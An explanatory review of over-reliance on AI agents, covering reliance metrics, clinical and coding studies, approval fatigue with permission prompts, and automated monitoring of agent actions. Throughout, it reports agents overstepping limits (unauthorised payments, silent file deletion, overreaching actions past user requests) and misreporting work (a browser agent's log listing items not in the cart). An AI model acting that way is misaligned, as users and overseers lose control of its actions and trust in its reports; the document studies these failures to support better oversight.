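# Over-reliance on AI agents in professional work and how to keep humans responsible for outcomes

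## What over-reliance on an AI agent is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on an AI agent occurs when a person accepts the agent's output or action although it is wrong, or hands over work without the means to notice and correct failures. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools to do things such as edit files, run programs, fill in web forms or send payments. Companies use agents to write software, review documents and process invoices, usually with an employee nominally in charge. That employee is actually in charge only to the extent that they can understand, monitor, correct and stop the system, an ability called human oversight. Most of the vocabulary for over-reliance predates AI agents and comes from research on automation in aviation and, later, on computer advice to doctors.

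The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and point out that leading companies still emphasize different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent argue that a system can be more or less agentic along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (roughly, whether the system stays consistent across its memory, context and intent). Autonomy and interaction with the environment matter most to a supervisor, because an agent with both may already have acted by the time anyone checks its work.

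### Judging actions as well as answers

A chatbot's reply has no effect until somebody uses it, so the user can check it first and discard it if necessary. With an agent, the user also has to judge a series of actions, many of which take effect before any final answer appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists failures such as agents silently editing or deleting files, making unauthorised financial transactions, or publishing private data. Some of these actions are hard to reverse and some are irreversible, so a review of the finished product comes too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise rates agents as riskier because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

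The user's job changes too. While trying to get work done with an agent, the user must also grant it permissions, check its choices, consider the safety of each step and foresee the consequences. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that the information needed for these tasks arrives faster than anyone can meaningfully review it, and that repeated permission requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve action after action.

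Checking an agent's work differs from reading a chatbot's reply because the user may also need to check what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. Because the log was plausible, reading it more carefully would not have exposed the mistake, and the participant had to look at the cart itself.

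### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a bookkeeper supervises an agent that matches supplier invoices to orders and pays them. A forged email gives new bank details for a regular supplier. The agent updates the record and includes the supplier in Friday's payment batch. The bookkeeper approves it, and the money goes to a fraudster.

The bookkeeper was responsible for the task because paying the right people was part of the job, no matter who or what typed in the numbers. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and face consequences for it. It may fall on the bookkeeper, but it may equally fall on the finance director who allowed the agent to change bank details. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Depending on contracts and the law, the loss might stay with the company, which is the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system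 in its own work), or move in part to a bank or to the developer that built the agent. The bookkeeper could lose the job over the payment without being liable for any of the loss. The company could still owe the supplier its money even if no one there had been careless.

A person who delegates a task to an agent keeps all of these duties but can lose the understanding needed to carry them out. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between authorship and responsibility, in which programmers who work with coding agents must still answer for code they did not write or closely follow.

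### Over-reliance and its opposite

Heavy reliance on an agent can be appropriate. A bookkeeper who has good evidence that an agent matches invoices correctly, and who can catch and reverse the occasional error, can reasonably let it match ten thousand of them. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct output or advice. A bookkeeper who redoes every match by hand and overrules the agent where it was right wastes time and sometimes makes the results less accurate.

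Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. The paper also explains that if a system's errors follow no pattern a person could recognise, judging each case separately gains nothing, and the best policy is to follow whichever of the two, person or system, is right more often. If the system is right 99% of the time and the person half the time, always following the system maximises performance. Human checking improves the result only if the checker knows enough to recognise at least some of the errors.

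Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it produces in clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. People can also over-rely for other reasons, such as a deadline or a lack of the skill to check.

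*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures provide little evidence of how often radiologists are misled in practice. They do show that long experience protects readers only partially. The comparison doesn't show how each reader would have rated the same image without a suggestion.

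### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To close that gap, researchers borrow a design from psychology studies of how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who were misled by the AI from people who would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and his co-authors built two measures on this design, both limited to cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer is correct, but not both.

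Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong adopts correct advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was right resists wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

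Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each run from 0 to 1, and the ideal is 1 on both. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, low relative self-reliance means over-reliance, and one person can show both.

Simpler statistics do not separate over-reliance from appropriate reliance. The agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's, is 100% for someone who copies every answer. The switch fraction is how often people who first disagreed with the system adopt its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes it among measures that show how much people rely on AI but not whether they should have. The accuracy of the final decision has the same weakness, yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), found that it was the most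 common measure, used in 16 of 22 experiments.

In Schemmer's own experiment, under-reliance was the larger problem. About 200 online recruits judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants kept 72% of their correct answers when the AI gave wrong advice, but switched to the AI's correct answer in only 30% of the cases where their own was wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the second figure rose to 39% and the first hardly changed.

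Later evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often as before (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). In the statistical analysis, explanations moved people towards the AI's answer about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. In an experiment where the AI is mostly right, that shift raises the overall share of appropriate decisions.

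### Forty-six physicians and a citing assistant

Most studies of this kind use lay participants, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied the two measures to 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered unaided, then saw the answer of CORA, an assistant that runs on a language model, with passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The physician marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. CORA's retrieval is agent-like because it searches its library in up to three rounds and checks after each whether it has found enough. However, CORA takes no actions that affect the world, and the physicians had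 only a single answer and its sources to judge.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians did better with CORA, eight did equally well and one did worse. The published counts are enough to work out what happened in every combination of first answer, advice and final answer:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 110 | correct AI reliance |
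| wrong | right | wrong | 61 | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 31 | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 17 | over-reliance |
| right | right | right | 467 | outside both measures |
| right | right | wrong | 6 | outside both measures |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 44 | outside both measures |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | outside both measures |

Relative AI reliance is therefore 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance is 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. These physicians distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, though imperfectly. Chanda and colleagues note that outright automation bias would instead produce near-total adoption of correct advice and almost no resistance to wrong advice.

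CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions in the table, or 87.5%. A physician who copied every answer would on average have been right more often than the physicians who judged the answers for themselves, but would have scored zero on relative self-reliance. The physicians did not meet Schemmer's strictest criterion for appropriate reliance, which requires person and AI together to outperform each of them alone.

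Both rates were very different when physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer. Where CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 17 of 50 cases (34%) if they judged that no citation supported it, and in 93 of 121 (76.9%) if they judged that at least one did. Where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no supporting citation. If they saw one, they kept it in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) and gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in the other 15.

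The 35% rate is based on only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also recorded how physicians rated the citations but did not vary the citations themselves. A physician already half persuaded by CORA may have rated its sources more favorably, in which case the rating is partly a result of the deference and not its cause. There was also no group that saw CORA's answers without sources. Still, the gap between 92% and 35% is hard to attribute to chance. The physicians had some reason to rely on the citations, since CORA was right more often when its citations held up (92.9% of questions against 65.8%, going by majority vote among the raters), but people tend to stop questioning a cue that is usually informative.

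At these rates, average accuracy can improve while a dangerous kind of error grows. If CORA's answers always appeared well supported, and physicians always behaved as they did in the well-supported cases, they would correct about 131 of the 171 wrong answers where CORA could help, up from 110, but keep about 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, down from 31. Overall accuracy would rise by roughly one percentage point, while the number of right answers lost to wrong advice would rise from 17 to about 31. The tool would have harmed the patients in those additional fourteen or so cases, because their doctors had the right answer before consulting it. Anyone who tracked accuracy alone would record an improvement. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

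### Work that runs over many steps

Both measures require a person to answer before seeing the AI's answer, but people who delegate a task to an agent usually don't attempt it first. Programmers, for example, rarely write a program themselves just to see whether the coding agent's version would change their mind. An employer could have staff do a sample of tasks without the agent for comparison, but this would use up some of the time the agent is meant to save.

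The two rates also can't be calculated reliably unless the correct answer is fixed. In the browser study, people's idea of a correct result shifted as the agent worked, and some changed the task after seeing its final answer. Even under generous scoring that allowed for such changes, people working with the agent failed in five of ten attempts to save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file, and in ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Most of the recipe searches that failed did so because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant part of the page. The two rates don't capture this kind of error, because the agent missed information rather than making a false statement that the person could have rejected.

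Any measure that counts cases must also define a case, since an agent may take two hundred steps and get only one wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, because the plan does not contain it. Counting cases also gives a misspelt file name the same weight as a payment to a fraudster, and gives full credit to a bookkeeper who spots forged bank details after the money has gone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and proposes human decisions at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. On that view, a supervisor who approves most steps without checking them may be doing the job properly, provided those steps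 did not need checking.

Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments score each interaction separately and that few follow how reliance develops as people get used to a system. This is a serious gap for agents because people supervise them for months.

The survey of world-acting systems suggests measuring oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it demands and whether the situation recovers. Dissanayake and colleagues did part of this using seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose. They had 36 people supervise a coding agent and separately measured how thorough and confident participants felt, what checking they visibly did, and whether they fixed the planted defect. In 65 of 71 tasks with a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. They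 fixed the defect in 28. The method needs no first human answer and catches omissions, so it suits agents better than the two reliance rates do. However, participants fixed one planted defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, so a catch rate depends heavily on which mistakes the experimenter plants.

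## Why people approve an agent's work without checking it

A person who approves an agent's work unread may be tired or rushed. They may also have noticed that checking almost never finds anything. A check takes time on every item and pays off only on the few where something is wrong and the checker spots it, so it is worth doing when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance of an error, $d$ the chance that the check finds it, $L$ the loss if the error goes undetected, and $c$ the cost of checking.

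Suppose the bookkeeper's agent gets one invoice in 200 wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, each missed error costs the company $2,000, and a check takes $4 worth of time. Each check saves 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $6 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better agent gets only one invoice in 500 wrong, the same check saves $2.40 on average, so a sensible company skips it.

Skipping the check cancels the safety gained from the better agent. With the first agent and a check on every invoice, 0.2% of invoices still go out wrong, because the check misses 40% of the errors. The same share go out wrong with the better agent and no checks. The company saves the $4 per invoice, which may be worthwhile, but it shouldn't expect fewer bad payments.

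Suppose the bookkeeper personally bears only a tenth of any loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, but has to find the full $4 worth of time in a busy day. The check is then worth 60 cents to the bookkeeper with the first agent and 24 cents with the second, so the bookkeeper skips it in both cases. The agent would have to get one invoice in 30 wrong for checking to be worth the bookkeeper's time.

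People deciding whether to check don't know these numbers precisely, and averages can mislead. At the better agent's error rate, checking a $200,000 payment is worth $240, so a habit of skipping checks on small invoices becomes expensive when a large one arrives. The idea that people check less when checking takes more effort has some experimental support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

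### When delegating unchecked is the rational choice

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same problem more fully. A worker chooses how often to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and finds effort a burden. The institution has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. In the basic model, the worker is rational and knows how accurate the AI is, so any over-reliance comes from incentives alone.

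In this model, the worker's gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in the AI's accuracy can therefore move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task without checking the results.

The paper's example has a worker who succeeds at 75% of tasks and an AI that succeeds at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. By delegating without checking, the worker therefore loses an average of 1.4 units per task in extra failures. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors will delegate whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The institution loses 2.6 units and gains back only three-tenths of the effort saved, which in this example never makes up the loss.

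If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating without checking. Someone who needs one unit of effort to do the task, and who used to do it by hand, therefore hands it over. The better AI leads to worse work, because the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This effect disappears once the AI outperforms the worker. Huang and colleagues find a similar problem in training. A worker who becomes slightly better at checking may start to delegate before they can check well enough to make up for the AI's mistakes.

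Researchers have applied the model to little data so far. To show how one might fit it, Huang and colleagues used the records of a single clinician who had read 38 cases both with and without an AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, but losing some accuracy to save time is the kind of trade-off the model describes.

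### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the most data on how people respond to approval requests from software. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required users' approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier count, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

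Most commands are harmless, so a user who reads every one carefully will still approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rejection rate for plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code presents for approval, is more informative. Users rejected 39% of them. Part of the gap between plans and commands arises because a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, while there is little to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder. But people evidently do read plans, and many no longer want to see individual requests at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

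To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

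People stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937 with the check alone, so human review of this quality added about half a percentage point to the catch rate.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to working programmers. The testers worked in an artificial workspace with none of their own code to lose, so their $L$ in the formula was close to zero. Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted customers to switch to. The decline over a session may partly reflect a change in who was being measured, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Even so, about six in seven of these paid professionals approved a command they should have refused, although they knew somebody was evaluating them.

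Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. In the earlier test, the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, often because the check treated a vague remark by the user as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

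Part of the trouble lies in what the prompts contain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little to go on. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Reading that prompt with great care would raise $c$ and leave $d$ near zero. (Incident reports can't show how often such approvals go well.)

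Approval fatigue also means that $d$ isn't fixed, because each request uses up some of the attention available for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and concludes that asking a person about every action can be less safe than asking about a few. In an invented example, a session has 300 actions, one of them dangerous, and a filter shows the user only the five that look riskiest. If those five include the dangerous action 80% of the time, and a fresh reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous actions they see, the user stops it 48% of the time. A user who reviews all 300 might be tired enough by the time it appears to stop it only 10% of the time. The result depends on the filter, because the user can't stop a dangerous action that it fails to show them.

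Fewer prompts don't always help, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately and let 40% of the overreaching ones through. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when prompted.

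Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 decisions to make, supervising was their whole job, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. The prompts also described actions in everyday terms. Automated review did worse in Yan's study, letting through about 46%, so Anthropic's 89% may not be typical of such systems. It is harder to recognise that an agent has gone beyond a request to book a trip than that it has issued a destructive command.

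Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners said that how closely they checked an agent's work depended on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how far they trusted the agent, but also on time pressure, which has no bearing on whether the action is safe. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because a user who keeps approving may just be tired.

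### What experienced users do instead

People who have used an agent for a long time approve less and intervene more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between two stops.)

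Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and the change would be a reasonable way to use limited attention.

The figures don't show that interruptions catch the errors that matter. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones for whom the agent worked well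 enough to keep using, so newcomers may develop different habits.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents that use its models directly suggest that people supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Some customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

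### Habituation or better agents?

The decline in the tester study happened within one session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline over seven months of 2025. It followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and together they completed 11,429 reviews. Approval rates look low because GitHub reviewers can also ask for revisions or only comment.

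Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience with agent code the reviewer had at the time. Approval rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most, and requests for revision fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the comments were shorter.

In a more cautious comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, less than half as much. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. The median time between the agent submitting its code and the review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that the code was waiting in a growing queue rather than being read for longer.

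They favour habituation, in which people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. But if the agents simply got better, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less. All four agents in the main analysis received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the code. They ran several checks, which help less than one would like:

- **Experience against date.** If better agents were the cause, approval should follow the calendar more than the reviewer's own experience. In separate analyses of 343 reviewers, experience was the stronger predictor. For any one reviewer, though, experience and date rise together, and with a median of 17 reviews each it is very hard to separate them.
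- **Code written by people.** Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming lenient in general. Improving agents would produce the same contrast.
- **Several agents.** Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin (about nine to ten percentage points). That counts against a single product having improved, but not against all of them having done so.
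- **Fewer comments.** Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most. Some of that link is built in, because a reviewer who sends code back normally explains why, and clean code needs less comment anyway.

The median size of the changes stayed flat, which rules out the simplest rival explanation, that agents were submitting smaller pieces of work. The data otherwise fit either explanation, and both probably contribute. Anthropic's tester study is better evidence for habituation, because the commands were clearly dangerous whenever they appeared and people still caught fewer of them as they saw more prompts. To settle the question for code review, researchers would have to track defects found after release, or plant errors and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them over time.

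Why reviewers relax matters to a manager. Relaxing because the agent has improved is the right response to a lower $p$, but reviewers who relax out of habit will keep approving the agent's work even if the next version is worse.

### Where developers cut corners

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 who used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The participants mostly gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who supervise longer-running agents may work differently. The researchers identified four forms of oversight, and only the last resembles the usual picture of a person checking finished work.

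| Form of oversight | What developers did | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control (before giving the agent a task) | Wrote standing instructions, limited the agent's autonomy, listed things it must never delete | Some kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control anyway |
| Co-planning (before the agent starts work) | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, wrote a key fragment of code themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
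| Real-time monitoring (while the agent works) | Glanced at logs, noticed when a run took unusually long | Most rarely did it, and redirecting an agent in mid-task often failed |
| Post hoc review (afterwards) | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for fixes | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and each fix could mean reviewing everything again |

Developers break work into small tasks and agree on a plan partly because the resulting changes take less effort to review. They also check more carefully when the stakes are higher. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent work freely on a prototype for a demonstration.

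Reading code that someone else wrote is slow, however, and an agent produces a lot of code. One participant had spent a long time trying to change a font size because they hadn't written the code and weren't familiar with it. Developers under this pressure had adopted four shortcuts, each of which makes checking easier but misses a certain kind of error.

Some people checked the agent's plan instead of its work, and assumed the agent had followed the plan if it looked right. One said they couldn't review every step if they wanted to move fast, and routinely wrote detailed specifications that the agent could follow blindly. Checking only the plan misses departures from it and mistakes in details it leaves out.

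Others relied on tests. Code that passes its tests does at least something right, and the results take much less time to read than the code. One developer thought people could stop looking at the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But sometimes the agent has written the tests too, and tests catch only the errors they cover. The tests in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did not cover the planted defects.

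The third shortcut was to skim. Developers looked over function names, the agent's summary of its changes or a diagram they had asked it to draw, and looked more closely if something seemed odd. Skimming can reveal a missing component but is less useful for catching a plausible mistake. The summary also comes from the same system that made the mistake.

The fourth was to trust the agent with whatever they didn't understand. One participant admitted they had to trust the model on unfamiliar software libraries. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". This developer took the time to check but lacked the knowledge to recognise an error, so $d$ was low however long they looked. One participant gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when the agents agreed, which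 is reasonable only to the extent that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Anyone using a fast agent probably needs some of them. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors took a similar shortcut by treating a supporting citation as a sign that an answer was right.

### Whether training protects physicians

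Knowing how language models fail may not stop people from being misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other physicians' recommendations were unaltered.

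Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

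The training did not fully protect these physicians from the AI's errors. It may still have helped, since both groups had taken the course and there was no untrained group to compare them with. Both groups also used AI, and good advice probably raised the first group's scores above what they would have managed alone. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore be help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. The trial measures how much the quality of the advice affects trained physicians, and the effect was large.

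Other studies in medicine find smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. Pressure did seem to make the errors worse, because people's answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a randomised trial. Wrong AI answers misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so about one in ten of its wrong answers misled the pathologist. A hospital that looked only at the 0.2% might overestimate how well its pathologists catch the AI's errors. If the AI were wrong ten times as often on another kind of tissue, and pathologists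 worked in the same way, it would mislead them in about 2% of observations.

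## How the agent's own behaviour helps or hinders its supervisor

Much of what a supervisor knows about an agent's work comes from the agent's own questions, plan, requests for permission and final report. If the agent points out the one doubtful invoice in a batch, the supervisor can check it quickly and is likely to catch any error. If it reports the whole batch as fine, the supervisor has to search for the error or trust that there isn't one. Developers shape how agents report, so they also influence how many errors supervisors catch.

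OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its GPT models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the change was made because models now take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions don't cover, so they need good judgement as well as obedience.

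The Model Spec describes a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully meet. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Asking about an unclear instruction

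When a sales manager tells an agent to clean up the customer list before a mailing, a helpful agent asks whether to remove customers who haven't ordered for two years. An agent does harm if it deletes 3,000 of them without asking and reports only that the list is clean.

The agent needs to ask because the manager knows things it can't see. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The manager may know that the mailing is meant specifically for the dormant customers.

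OpenAI wants GPT to look past the literal wording of a request to the person's goal, but limits how far the model may guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. GPT should state its assumption or ask in unclear, sensitive or expensive cases, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German summary of the new text. It should also keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. For example, if a bookkeeper once lets an urgent payment skip the usual approval, GPT should not assume that later payments can skip it too.

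dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions and reports that, as tasks become more complex, Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. This is encouraging, because the agent can raise a problem that the user hasn't noticed. But the two counts are not independent, since a user has no reason to interrupt an agent that has already stopped. Counting questions also leaves out the more harmful cases, in which the agent guessed when it should have asked.

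When several agents work together, a question may never reach a person. Mitchell and colleagues point to failures in which one agent does not pass on information another needs, or does not request information it needs itself.

### Plans and irreversible steps

A plan helps a supervisor if it contains the decisions they would want to make. An agent about to move a company's billing records to a new system might list the tables it will change, the old records it will delete and the point at which it will stop for a check. A plan that reads "migrate billing data and tidy up" covers the same work but leaves out the deletion. Some developers check the plan instead of the work, so they could lose the records if they approved the second plan.

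The agent's actions also have to match the plan. Under the new Model Spec, GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or reaching the same result indirectly. It should also tell the user about trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where they matter.

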